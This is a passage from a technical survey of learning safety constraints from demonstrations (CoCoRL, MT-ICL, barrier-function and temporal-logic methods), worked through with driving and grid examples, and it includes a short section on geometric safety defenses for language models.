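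Give the learner a new reward equal to the sum of the two features, perhaps for an ambulance that gains from both. The best return in the triangle is 0.2, while the square allows 0.4. Policy regret is 0.2, half of what the learner could safely have earned. Other rewards fare differently:

| Reward per unit of speeding, tailgating | Best return in the square | Best return in the triangle | Policy regret |
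|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If both weights are positive, the regret is 0.2 times the smaller one. Otherwise it is zero, because one of the three drivers already demonstrated the best safe behavior. Whether three demonstrations are enough therefore depends on the new task.

A fourth driver at (0.2,0.2) expands the hull to the whole square. Its facets are then the two real limits, and the regret is zero for every reward that is linear in these features. A fourth driver at (0.15,0.2) instead would still raise the best sum to 0.35. One at (0.1,0.05) would add nothing, however different that driver's reward was, because that point is already inside the triangle. Lindner and colleagues prove in Theorems 3 and 4 that the hull approaches the true safe set as tasks accumulate, provided the demonstrators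 are optimal and their rewards are varied enough.

### Why no larger set is certain to be safe

We can't conclude from three demonstrations that the missing corner is safe. A joint limit on speeding and tailgating would be an odd traffic rule, but the data can't exclude one. If the real rule were $x + y \le 0.2$, all three drivers would still be safe, but a learner that sped and tailgated by 0.2 each would total 0.4, twice the limit.

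The same thing happens with any hull. Take a policy whose feature expectations $\mathbf{p}$ lie outside it. Because the hull is convex and closed, some flat boundary separates the two, so there are weights $\phi$ and a threshold $\xi$ with

$$\phi^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*) \le \xi \;\text{ for every demonstrator } i, \qquad \phi^\top \mathbf{p} > \xi$$

If the only constraint were $\phi^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi) \le \xi$, the demonstrations would be the same and all of them would be safe, but the policy at $\mathbf{p}$ would be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues conclude in Theorem 2 and Corollary 1 that the hull is the largest set that can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations.

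Knowing that the demonstrators were optimal wouldn't enlarge the set. The learner hasn't seen their rewards, which could be zero everywhere, and then every safe policy would be optimal. The demonstrations in the example can also be optimal for nonzero rewards. Under the joint rule, a driver who values speeding at 2 and tailgating at 1 does best at (0.2,0), and each of the other two positions is best for some driver.

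The result assumes that the learner knows nothing else about the costs. If no demonstrator is very cautious, the inferred safe set may therefore exclude cautious behaviour. For example, without the driver at (0,0), the hull of the other three drivers in the group contains only points with $x + y \ge 0.2$, so the learner would have to speed or tailgate. The geometry does not rule out a constraint that requires this, similar to the minimum speed on some motorways.

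An engineer can often rule this out by knowing that more speeding or tailgating never makes a policy safer, which means the weights in $\phi_j$ are all non-negative. Any policy with less of both features than some point in the hull then has lower costs than that point, so it must also be safe. A single demonstration at (0.2,0.2) would then be enough to show that the whole square is safe.

### What optimal demonstrators rule out

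The hull uses only what the demonstrators showed to be allowed. If the demonstrators were optimal and their rewards were linear in the features, the learner can also find policies that must be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues discuss such policies in Theorems 8 and 9, in an appendix.

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be one demonstrator's point and $\mathbf{f}_1, \dots, \mathbf{f}_n$ the points of the others. Starting at $\mathbf{v}$, move directly away from some or all of the others:

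$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{v} + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{f}_i), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

The points reachable in this way form a cone with its tip at $\mathbf{v}$. If the demonstrator's reward has unknown weights $\theta$, the return at $\mathbf{p}$ would be

$$\theta^\top \mathbf{p} = \theta^\top \mathbf{v} + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\theta^\top \mathbf{v} - \theta^\top \mathbf{f}_i)$$

The other points were all safe and available, so an optimal demonstrator did at least as well at $\mathbf{v}$ as at any of them, and no term in the sum is negative. If the demonstrator strictly preferred $\mathbf{v}$ to at least one of the points in the sum, then $\mathbf{p}$ would have been better than $\mathbf{v}$. An optimal demonstrator would have chosen $\mathbf{p}$ if it were safe, so even without knowing the reward, the learner can conclude that $\mathbf{p}$ is unsafe.

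In the driving example with all four drivers, the cone at (0.2,0.2) contains every point above 0.2 in both features. For example, we reach (0.3,0.3) by starting at (0.2,0.2) and moving away from (0.2,0) and (0,0.2) with $\alpha = 1/2$ each. The cone at (0.2,0) rules out heavier speeding with no tailgating if the driver there gained something from speeding.

The point (0.3,0.1) is also unsafe, since it breaks the limit on speeding, but it lies in none of the cones. The learner has to leave it undecided, because all four drivers could still be optimal if it were safe. If we added it to the true safe set, together with everything between it and the square, each driver would still be at a corner of the enlarged set, and every corner is the best point for some linear reward. The same argument applies to any point outside the cones, so the cones contain everything that optimal demonstrations alone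 can prove unsafe.

The cones depend on stronger assumptions than the hull does. For example, a timid driver at (0.1,0.1) might want to speed and tailgate more but not dare to. A learner that assumed this driver was optimal would extend the line from the demonstration at (0,0) through (0.1,0.1) and wrongly declare (0.15,0.15) unsafe. The hull would still be valid with this driver included. An indifferent driver would cause the same error in the cones, so the argument requires a strict preference somewhere.

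A learner that stays in the hull does not need the cones when it acts. The cones are more useful for deciding which demonstrations to collect, because only the undecided region can still turn out to be safe.

### Computing the hull

Lindner and colleagues find the facets with Quickhull, a standard convex hull algorithm whose running time grows steeply with the number of features. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) gives the running time as $O(N^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor})$ for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. With 100 demonstrations, this is on the order of $10^4$ operations for four features and $10^{20}$ for twenty, so the hull method is practical only for a small number of features.

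With too few demonstrations, the hull has no interior and Quickhull fails. An interior in $d$ dimensions requires at least $d+1$ points that do not all lie on a common flat surface, so drivers at (0.2,0) and (0,0.2) alone give only a line segment. The remedy is to find the smallest flat surface that contains all the points, run Quickhull within it, and require the learner to stay on it, with each equation written as two inequalities. For the two drivers, the added requirement is $x + y = 0.2$.

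A hull without an interior is often informative. If no demonstrator ever collides with another car, every point has a collision value of zero, and the added requirement correctly forbids collisions. But reinforcement learning rarely satisfies an equation exactly, so the learner needs some tolerance. Estimation errors can also push points slightly off the surface they belong on, producing a very thin hull whose long sides reflect only noise. Lindner and colleagues give a more cautious version of the hull for estimates from limited data, with its own guarantee (Theorem 5).

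Many demonstrations are redundant, and including all of them slows the computation and can add a great many tiny facets. Lindner and colleagues build the hull greedily instead. The learner starts from one point, measures how far each remaining demonstration lies from the current hull, adds the farthest, and repeats this until every remaining point is close enough. Finding the distance from a point $\mathbf{f}$ to the hull of the chosen points $\mathbf{f}_1,\dots,\mathbf{f}_n$ is a small quadratic programme:

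$$\min_{\lambda}\; \Big\|\mathbf{f} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \mathbf{f}_i\Big\| \quad \text{subject to } \lambda_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i = 1$$

In the driving example, the learner starts from (0,0) and first adds the farthest point, (0.2,0.2), which is about 0.28 away. The other two corners are each about 0.14 from the diagonal, and the learner adds them one after the other. It never adds a driver at (0.1,0.05).

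Stopping early is safe because a hull of fewer demonstrations lies inside the full one. If every leftover point is within $\varepsilon$ of the smaller hull, so is every point of the full hull, and stopping early lowers the return for a reward with weights $\theta$ by at most $\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|$.

### Can the learner do anything its demonstrators did not do?

Kim and colleagues object that such a learner cannot generalise because, they claim, CoCoRL forces it to "simply replay previous expert behavior". Whether they are right depends on the features.

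Suppose that the features record everything, with a separate indicator for each action in each state. The feature expectations are then the full occupancy measure. A policy in the hull takes each action in each state exactly as often as some mixture of the demonstrators does, so it never takes an action in a state where none of them took it. Its return under any reward whatever is

$$G_r(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, G_r(\pi_i^*) \le \max_i G_r(\pi_i^*)$$

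It can do no better than the demonstrator who happens to be best at the new task, and here the objection holds in full.

The same limit applies with only a few features if the new reward is a weighted sum of them. The return is then a linear function on the hull, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner corresponds to a demonstrator. The ambulance in the triangle got 0.2, the same as two of the three drivers would have got under its reward. In Lindner and colleagues' experiments, CoCoRL matched but did not beat an idealised form of imitation when rewards were linear and the environment stayed the same.

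But the safety features often don't measure the goal of a new task. Suppose that all the recorded drivers turned left or right at a junction, and that the new reward is 1 for reaching the road straight ahead. Each recorded driver would score 0. A policy that goes straight on, with 0.1 of speeding and 0.05 of tailgating, lies inside the triangle. Theorem 1 guarantees that this policy is safe if the rules depend only on these two habits. The learner can therefore score 1 with a manoeuvre that nobody demonstrated. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, CoCoRL used four features and learned to drive straight on from recordings of turns.

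The objection is therefore right about the upper limit on the learner's performance for some problems and wrong for others. For every reward and every choice of features, the best permitted policy is also never worse at the new task than the best demonstrator's policy, because the hull contains all the demonstrators' policies. If all these policies would do badly at the new task and the features are very detailed, this guarantee is weak, and the learner might be as far from optimal as Kim and colleagues fear.

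A short list of features makes the learner more flexible, but someone has to choose the right features. If the rules also forbid driving on the pavement and no feature records it, a policy that uses the pavement can have ordinary values for speeding and tailgating, so it will fall inside the hull and be treated as safe. Theorem 1 then fails because one of the costs is no longer linear in the features. An unnecessary feature doesn't make the learner less safe, but it does hurt performance. If the list had included a feature for turning, all the recorded drivers would have had the same high value on it, and going straight on would have fallen outside the hull.

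The two methods are therefore more alike than the objection suggests. Kim and colleagues assume that the true constraint belongs to a reasonable set of candidates, which they call side information. Choosing features for CoCoRL also defines a set of candidates, consisting of all weighted sums of those features. But Kim and colleagues also use the demonstrators' rewards, which let a learner infer where a constraint kept a demonstrator from a higher reward and so go beyond the hull.

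### Safe sets in language models

Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CoCoRL, applied its geometric approach to large language models. They treat writing as a sequential decision problem in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). Their features are the model's internal activations, which are vectors with far too many dimensions for Quickhull.

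Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), learns the flat sides directly by gradient descent. It needs examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Training pushes each safe example inside all the sides, by a margin, and each unsafe example outside at least one. If the model's activations lie outside the permitted region when it is about to produce a token, the method changes them as little as it can to bring them back in. For each of three models, Chen and colleagues trained this defence on three types of attack and tested it on nine. Attacks succeeded considerably less often against SaP than against most of the other defences they compared it with, and the models using SaP kept their accuracy on a general knowledge test.

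SaP keeps little of CoCoRL's guarantee. It learns a boundary between labelled examples, and a new input can fall on the wrong side, as with any classifier. On Llama2-7B, one of the three models, the learned region classified about 91% of test examples correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary neural network of the same size. SaP also checks the activations at a single moment, whereas a CMDP constraint limits an expected total over a whole policy. And it needs unsafe examples, which CoCoRL was designed to do without. Relying on them makes more sense for text than for driving, because unsafe text is easy to find and collecting it harms nobody.

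Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, asked how many flat sides such a region needs. When they trained a separate classifier for each of 14 categories of harm, starting from random directions, the best number ranged from 4 to 25. They then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. With these features, two sides were best in 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of roughly 95% to 99% on its instruction-tuned version. A simple boundary may therefore be enough when the features suit the problem. Uehara and colleagues also fit cones, but these enclose clusters of examples labelled unsafe and are unrelated to the cones of Theorem 8.

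Recent methods for sequential control, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, mostly assume known rewards. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) assume in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that the learner can observe the rewards. Their method is designed to balance caution against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps.

MOCI, the method of Shah and colleagues, estimates unknown preferences, but it starts with everything permitted and bans one cell at a time. If no traveller would have wanted to enter a cell, banning it hardly raises the probability of the recorded routes, so MOCI may leave the cell open even if the real rules forbid it. CoCoRL starts with everything forbidden and permits only what the safe demonstrations show to be safe. With too little data, CoCoRL therefore loses reward, while MOCI might also permit unsafe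 behaviour.

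## How does a game recover a shared constraint when the rewards are known?

MT-ICL, the method of Kim and colleagues, assumes that high-reward behaviour which a safe demonstrator avoided is probably forbidden. It uses this idea to set up a game between two algorithms. A policy player searches for high-reward behaviour that the current constraint allows. A constraint player then searches for a cost function that assigns as much cost as possible to the policy player's behaviour and as little as possible to the demonstrator's.

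### The constrained learning step

Every time the constraint changes, the policy player has to solve a CMDP with a reward $r$, a cost function $c$ and a limit $\delta$ on the expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this into a small game of its own:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -G_r(\pi) + \lambda\,[J_c(\pi) - \delta]$$

Algorithm 1 of Kim and colleagues starts with $\lambda = 0$ and repeats two steps:

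1. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$ to get a policy $\pi$.
2. Change $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[J_c(\pi) - \delta])$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The output is a random mixture of all the policies found along the way, as in the coin-toss example.

### The game for a single task

Let $\pi^*$ be a safe demonstrator's policy and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of candidate cost functions, which must contain the true one, $c^*$. The learner should outscore the demonstrator by as much as it can without being costlier under any candidate:

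$$\min_{\pi}\; G_r(\pi^*) - G_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\,[J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi^*)] \le 0$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ contained every possible cost function, it would contain both $c$ and $-c$ for each $c$, and the learner could satisfy the condition only by copying the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. The learner can improve on the demonstrator only because someone has restricted $\mathcal{C}$ to a smaller set of possible constraints.

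Kim and colleagues assume that the sets of policies and candidates are convex and compact. They add a multiplier and swap the order of the players, which gives

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\min_{\pi}\; G_{r-\lambda c}(\pi^*) - G_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)$$

For a fixed cost function, the inner part of the game is the constrained learning step, with the demonstrator's cost as the limit. The demonstrator always meets that limit, so the learner can earn at least as much reward as the demonstrator. The constraint player chooses the cost function that minimizes the learner's advantage.

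Algorithm 2 plays this game in rounds. In round $n$, the policy player runs the constrained learning step with the current cost function $c_n$ and the limit $J_{c_n}(\pi^*)$, and finds a policy $\hat{\pi}_n$. The constraint player then chooses

$$c_{n+1} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\,[J_c(\hat{\pi}_m) - J_c(\pi^*)] - R(c)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $R$ is a regulariser, a term that discourages abrupt changes of cost function. After $N$ rounds, the algorithm returns whichever cost function does best on validation data.

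The sum runs over all past policies because a constraint player that reacted only to the latest one could cycle forever. Suppose two forbidden shortcuts lead to the same goal, and the player can penalize only one of them heavily at a time. It would penalize the first shortcut, see the learner move to the second, then penalize that one and leave the first without a penalty again. A player that responds to both policies spreads the penalty over both shortcuts. The update is an instance of Follow the Regularized Leader, a standard no-regret algorithm. "No-regret" means that, averaged over many rounds, the player does almost as well as if it had used the best single cost function chosen with all the policies known in advance.

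### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

The constraint player's score in round $n$ for a cost function $c$ is

$$\ell_n(c) = \frac{1}{H}\,[J_c(\hat{\pi}_n) - J_c(\pi^*)]$$

Its average regret $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the average score of the best fixed cost function minus the average score of the ones it actually played. Theorem 3.1 states that at least one of the cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_N$ leads the constrained learning step to a policy $\pi$ with

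$$J_{c^*}(\pi) - J_{c^*}(\pi^*) \le \bar{\epsilon} H \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_r(\pi) \ge G_r(\pi^*)$$

The learner earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator, and its true cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $\bar{\epsilon}H$, a bound that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

The second inequality holds because the demonstrator's policy is always among those the learner may choose. For the first, the true cost function is one of the candidates, so it cannot score better than the best fixed one. By the definition of regret,

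$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\,[J_{c^*}(\hat{\pi}_n) - J_{c^*}(\pi^*)] \;\le\; \bar{\epsilon}H + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\,[J_{c_n}(\hat{\pi}_n) - J_{c_n}(\pi^*)]$$

Each policy $\hat{\pi}_n$ stayed within its limit in its own round, so no term in the last sum is positive, and the right-hand side is at most $\bar{\epsilon}H$. The average excess cost over the rounds is therefore at most $\bar{\epsilon}H$, so at least one round has an excess cost of at most $\bar{\epsilon}H$.

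The proof doesn't identify that round. This hardly matters for the original task, because a learner that picks one of the $N$ policies at random for each episode has the average cost and return, so it satisfies both inequalities. It matters more for a new task, where the learner needs a cost function and can't reuse the old policies. The theorem also doesn't imply that the chosen cost function resembles $c^*$. The function only has to produce a good policy on the task used to learn it.

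### Why one task forbids too much

By linearity, the quantity the constraint player maximises is a sum over states and actions:

$$J_c(\hat{\pi}) - J_c(\pi^*) = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,[\mu_{\hat{\pi}}(s,a) - \mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)]$$

The constraint player gains by raising the cost wherever the learner goes more often than the demonstrator does. A learner with a bonus for randomness sometimes visits every reachable state, so a constraint player with enough freedom will assign a cost to all the reachable states that the demonstrator never visited. A cost then no longer implies that the demonstrator avoided something rewarding, because the random learner also visits states that bring it no reward.

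Kim and colleagues see the same tendency in earlier work such as *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Like MOCI, that paper's method selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

The result is less drastic if the demonstrator is random too. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, analysed an idealised version of the game in which the constraint player is a perfect classifier of the states that the two policies visit. Its best cost function after one round is

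$$c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\hat{\pi}}(s)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each policy visits state $s$. The cost is infinite exactly where the learner goes and the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator wanders at random over everything that is safe, the infinite region contains no safe states.

That region is usually larger than the set of accidents. A car heading for a tree too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but no safe demonstrator will be in that position. Qadri and colleagues prove that the idealised game recovers the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube.

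Real demonstrators visit only the states their task takes them to. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrators with different tasks can compensate for this, because the denominator becomes the sum of all their visits, and a state has a finite cost as long as one safe demonstrator visits it.

### One constraint for several tasks

The multi-task game has $K$ rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and a demonstrator $\pi_k^*$ for each. Every task gets its own policy and multiplier, and all tasks share one cost function:

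$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K \ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[G_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_k^*) - G_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_k)\Big]$$

In each round, Algorithm 3 solves $K$ constrained learning problems. It then updates the cost function once, using the differences between the learner and the demonstrator summed over all tasks and all past rounds.

Unlike the single-task version, Algorithm 3 sets the cost limit to zero throughout, because a new task has no demonstrator whose cost could serve as the limit.

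The constraint player also searches only the candidates under which every demonstrator is safe:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{C}} = \{c \in \mathcal{C} \;:\; J_c(\pi_k^*) \le 0 \text{ for every task } k\}$$

The zero limit is slightly looser than the objective above, which limits each learner's cost to that of its own demonstrator. If a demonstrator's cost is well below zero, the learner no longer has to match it. In return, the same limit on the learned cost function applies to any reward, and Kim and colleagues use this in Theorem 3.5 to bound the average performance on new tasks.

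### One round on a small grid

A worked example shows what the second task contributes. The grid has two rows of five cells, with A1 to A5 above B1 to B5. Both tasks start in B1. The first task's goal is B4 and the second's is B3. Each move loses one point, and the episode ends at the goal. The demonstrators know that cell B2 is forbidden, but the learner does not.

The first demonstrator goes up to A1, along the top row to A4 and down to B4, which takes five moves. The second follows the top row to A3 and goes down to B3, which takes four. Each candidate cost function assigns a cost between 0 and 1 to each visit to a cell.

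In the first round the cost function is zero everywhere. Both learners go straight along the bottom row through B2, and each saves two moves. The constraint player then compares visits:

| Cell | Task 1, learner minus demonstrator | Task 2, learner minus demonstrator | Sum | Can the cell carry a charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | yes |
| B3 | +1 | 0 | +1 | no |
| A1, A2, A3 | −1 each | −1 each | −2 each | no |
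| A4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| B1, B4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| A5, B5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Given only the first task, the constraint player would penalize B2 and B3 equally, because the learner crossed both and the demonstrator crossed neither. The resulting constraint would fully explain the first demonstration, but a learner later sent to B3 could not reach it without violating that constraint.

B3's total difference over both tasks is still positive, but the restriction to $\tilde{\mathcal{C}}$ rules out a positive cost there. The second demonstrator finished in B3, and no cell has a negative cost, so any positive cost in B3 would put that demonstrator over the limit of zero. B2 is the only cell with a positive total that can have a positive cost. Suppose the constraint player sets B2's cost to 1.

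In the second round, each learner starts with a multiplier of 0 and, say, a step size of 1.5. The detour loses two more points than the direct route, so the direct route still scores higher at multipliers of 0 and 1.5. At 3, the detour scores higher, so the constraint cost drops to zero and the multiplier stops rising. After 100 iterations, two of the 100 policies in the mixture go through B2, so the learner enters the forbidden cell in 2% of episodes. Longer runs reduce this share. If each move in the second task subtracted ten points, its multiplier would have to exceed 20, while 3 would still be enough for the first task.

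The first learner now has two safe five-move routes, one through A4 and one through B3. If it takes the B3 route, the difference for that cell grows again, but the constraint player still can't penalize it. Apart from the few early policies in the mixtures, neither learner now outscores its demonstrator, and the recovered constraint is the true one.

Nobody entered A5 or B5, so the constraint player has no reason to assign them a cost, and a regulariser that penalises large costs will keep their costs at zero. If the learners had a bonus for randomness, however, they would sometimes enter the fifth column, and the constraint player would then forbid both cells. A third demonstrator with a goal in B5 would show that B5 is allowed. So in this game, additional tasks help only if they take a demonstrator to new cells.

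### What replaces the theory in practice

Kim and colleagues represent the cost function with a neural network that maps a state to a number between 0 and 1. They cannot optimise a network exactly over $\tilde{\mathcal{C}}$, so they train it by regression. They assign the label 1 to states the learners visited and −1 to states the demonstrators visited, then minimise the squared error.

If learners visit a state $L$ times and demonstrators visit it $D$ times, the squared error is smallest at

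$$\frac{L - D}{L + D}$$

or at 0 if this is negative, since the network cannot go lower. In the grid example, after one round on both tasks, B2 would get $(2-0)/2 = 1$ and B3 would get $(2-1)/3 = 1/3$. Kim and colleagues draw their learned mazes with a cut-off of 0.5, which would mark B2 as a wall and leave B3 open. After the first task alone, both cells would get 1.

Unlike in the theory, a demonstrator's visit to a state lowers its value under regression but doesn't prevent the constraint from penalizing it. If learners had crossed B3 ten times and a demonstrator only once, the cell's value would be 9/11, or about 0.82, and the learned constraint would forbid it even though a safe demonstrator had been there.

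The other changes mostly keep training stable or cheap:

- **Weights.** In the multi-task objective, each task's cost difference is multiplied by $\lambda_k$, so tasks in which the constraint binds hardest would count for more. Kim and colleagues found that weighting all the data equally worked well enough.
- **Multipliers.** The update in Algorithm 1 reacts to the violations accumulated so far, so it tends to overshoot and then swing back. Kim and colleagues use a PID controller, the kind of feedback rule found in many thermostats, which also reacts to the size of the current violation and to how fast it is changing.
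- **Warm starts.** At the start of each round, the policy first learns to imitate the demonstrations directly (behaviour cloning). This reduces how much trial and error the constrained learning step needs.
- **Looser early limits.** A poor early cost function can give the demonstrator an extremely low cost, which the learner then cannot match. In the single-task experiments, the limit therefore starts above the demonstrator's cost, by 20 for a speed constraint and 100 for a position constraint, and the extra allowance shrinks to zero during training.

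The policy also receives the current value of the cost function as an input, which Kim and colleagues describe as crucial for successful training.

The game still requires a lot of computation. The published settings imply about 4 million simulated steps to learn a single speed limit and 10 million to learn a single boundary line. For the ten-goal maze, Kim and colleagues simplified the policy player. A planner finds a route on a ten-by-ten grid, and pretrained controllers, one for each compass direction, follow it. Qadri and colleagues stopped at about 200 start-goal pairs because each pair required training a full reinforcement learning model.

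Zhang and colleagues consider this burden and the risk of unsafe exploration unacceptable in safety-critical settings. Their method learns from recorded safe demonstrations without further exploration.

### Replacing reinforcement learning with a safety filter

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (October 2025) keeps the constraint player but replaces the policy player. Its learner has a reference controller instead of a reward function. The controller heads for the goal and ignores safety, and a filter corrects its commands when they become dangerous.

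The filter relies on a control barrier function $B$, which is zero or positive in states that the system can keep safe and negative elsewhere. At state $x$ the filter chooses the command $u$ closest to the reference command that satisfies

$$\dot{B}(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under that command and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from danger, $B$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary $B$ is zero and may not fall at all, so the system can't cross. Finding the command is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve at every time step.

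Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the reference controller from random starting states and use the learned constraint to label the states it visits as safe or unsafe.
2. Train a neural network for $B$ on these labels.
3. Run the reference controller with the filter and record where it goes.
4. Retrain the constraint to tell these states from the demonstrators', with the same labels of 1 and −1 that Kim and colleagues use.

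A learned constraint suits this purpose because a barrier function has to exclude every state from which failure is inevitable, including states where failure has not yet happened. Qadri and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the game recovers exactly this set of states.

The main drawback is that the designer must know the equations of motion, because the filter has to predict how each command will change $B$. MT-ICL does not need them. However, no round requires reinforcement learning, and the method produces a filter that can run in real time. Training can take even less computation when there are few control inputs. The learner then tries a grid of possible commands, rejects those that lead into states that violate the constraint, and trains the barrier function only in the last round. The method extends to several tasks by giving each one its own reference controller and pooling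 the visited states.

The method still tends to forbid too much. In one experiment, a robot had to avoid a round obstacle. The demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked the empty space farther away as unsafe.

### Rules about the order of events

A cost function on states and actions can't express a rule such as "stay out of the blue area until you have reached the green one", because whether entering the blue area is allowed depends on whether the green one has already been reached. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) adapts the game to such rules. Its constraints are formulas in temporal logic, which combines simple comparisons, such as whether a distance is below 0.25, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula can also require a behavior, such as visiting the red, green and blue areas in that order.

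Formulas have no gradient, so the constraint player uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between them, changes or inserts operators at random and tunes the numbers in the comparisons. A formula's fitness is the share of the learners' past trajectories that violate it, or zero if any demonstration violates it. Cho and colleagues thus let a single demonstration rule out a constraint, as Kim and colleagues do in their theory but not in their regression. A penalty on long formulas favours simple rules.

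The policy player has to keep track of how much of a rule it has fulfilled. Cho and colleagues translate the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state when relevant events occur, and add the automaton's current state to the agent's observations. This state records whether the agent has already reached the green area.

Violations are also hard to trace to individual actions, because the formula can be evaluated only on a complete trajectory. Cho and colleagues therefore score each stored trajectory by whether it broke the formula and how badly, and define the cost of an action in a given situation as the average score of the trajectories that contain it. A standard constrained learning algorithm with a multiplier can then use these costs.

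Kim and colleagues' theory doesn't specify which round's constraint to keep. In ILCL, Cho and colleagues keep the one whose policy comes closest to the demonstrators' actions. The learned formula is easier to read than a neural network, and engineers can apply it to a new layout of the same areas. But ILCL can learn only hard constraints, because it discards any formula that a demonstration violates.

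## What do better trajectories that nobody took reveal?

Control engineers usually work with hard constraints, and in 2018 Chou and colleagues used them to draw firm conclusions from a handful of demonstrations. Their learner knows each demonstrator's reward, the dynamics, the limits on the controls, and where each task starts and ends. An optimal demonstrator would have taken any better trajectory that was allowed, so every better one between the same two points must enter a forbidden state. (CoCoRL's unsafe cones rest on the same argument, applied to feature expectations.)

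MT-ICL also searches for high-reward behaviour that the demonstrators avoided, but it produces a single cost function. Chou and colleagues instead consider every constraint that fits the data and identify what those constraints have in common.

### From better trajectories to forbidden states

The learner divides the space into cells and gives each cell $i$ a variable $o_i$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Every demonstration and every better trajectory then adds a condition:

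$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} o_i = 0, \qquad \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{better trajectory}} o_i \ge 1$$

The conditions from all the tasks go into one integer programme, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns, whose solution must satisfy them all. The rewards only determine which trajectories count as better, so they can be quite different from task to task.

Many solutions usually remain, but a cell is guaranteed unsafe if every solution forbids it. To test a cell, the learner adds the condition $o_i = 0$ and runs the solver again. If no solution is left, the cell must be forbidden.

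On a small grid, the learner can list all the better trajectories. A continuous space has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues draw a random sample with a method called hit-and-run. It starts from one better trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, checks that the result is still physically possible and better than the demonstration, and repeats.

A long trajectory of this kind is weak evidence, because it shows only that something along it is forbidden. The learner learns more by changing a short piece of the demonstration and keeping the rest. If only one state differs from the demonstration, that state must be forbidden. This works when rewards add up step by step, because improving a piece then improves the whole trajectory.

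### Two tasks, one forbidden cell

Take the ten-cell grid from the previous section, where each move loses one point and B2 is forbidden, and call its first demonstrator the courier. The courier reached B4 from B1 by the detour along the top row, and the only shorter route runs through B2 and B3. The learner can therefore conclude that

$$o_{B2} + o_{B3} \ge 1,$$

but it can't tell which of the two cells is forbidden, or whether both are.

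A cleaner walks from B5 through B4 to B3. No shorter route exists, so this demonstration alone doesn't prove that any cell is forbidden. But it shows that B3 is safe, and putting $o_{B3} = 0$ into the courier's inequality leaves only $o_{B2} = 1$.

| Demonstrations used | Cells shown to be safe | Possible sets of forbidden cells | Guaranteed unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 6 | 12 | none |
| Cleaner | 3 | 128 | none |
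| Both | 8 | 2 | B2 |

The courier's detour is evidence that the courier gave up reward to satisfy the constraint. The cleaner gave up no reward, so the cleaner's demonstrations contributed only coverage. A task can therefore be useful even if the constraint doesn't affect it.

The two remaining possibilities differ in whether A5 is also forbidden. If it is, no demonstration would prove it. Any sensible route through A5 goes from A4 to B5 or back, and going through B4 is just as short, so nobody loses points by avoiding A5.

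Chou and colleagues had the same problem on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle. After four demonstrations, the visited cells alone left 256 possible obstacles. Adding the better trajectories cut this number to three. More demonstrations could not have reduced it further, because no task has a better path that passes through only one of the two cells that were still uncertain.

### What the learner can't recover

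Even unlimited demonstrations don't reveal the inside of a large obstacle if the learner works with separate cells. To prove that a state is forbidden, the learner needs a better trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe, so the forbidden state must be one time step away from a safe one. If a robot moves at most ten centimetres per step, the learner can prove only the outermost ten centimetres of an obstacle to be unsafe. This does limited harm to planning, because a robot with the same step length can't get inside without first landing in that outer layer.

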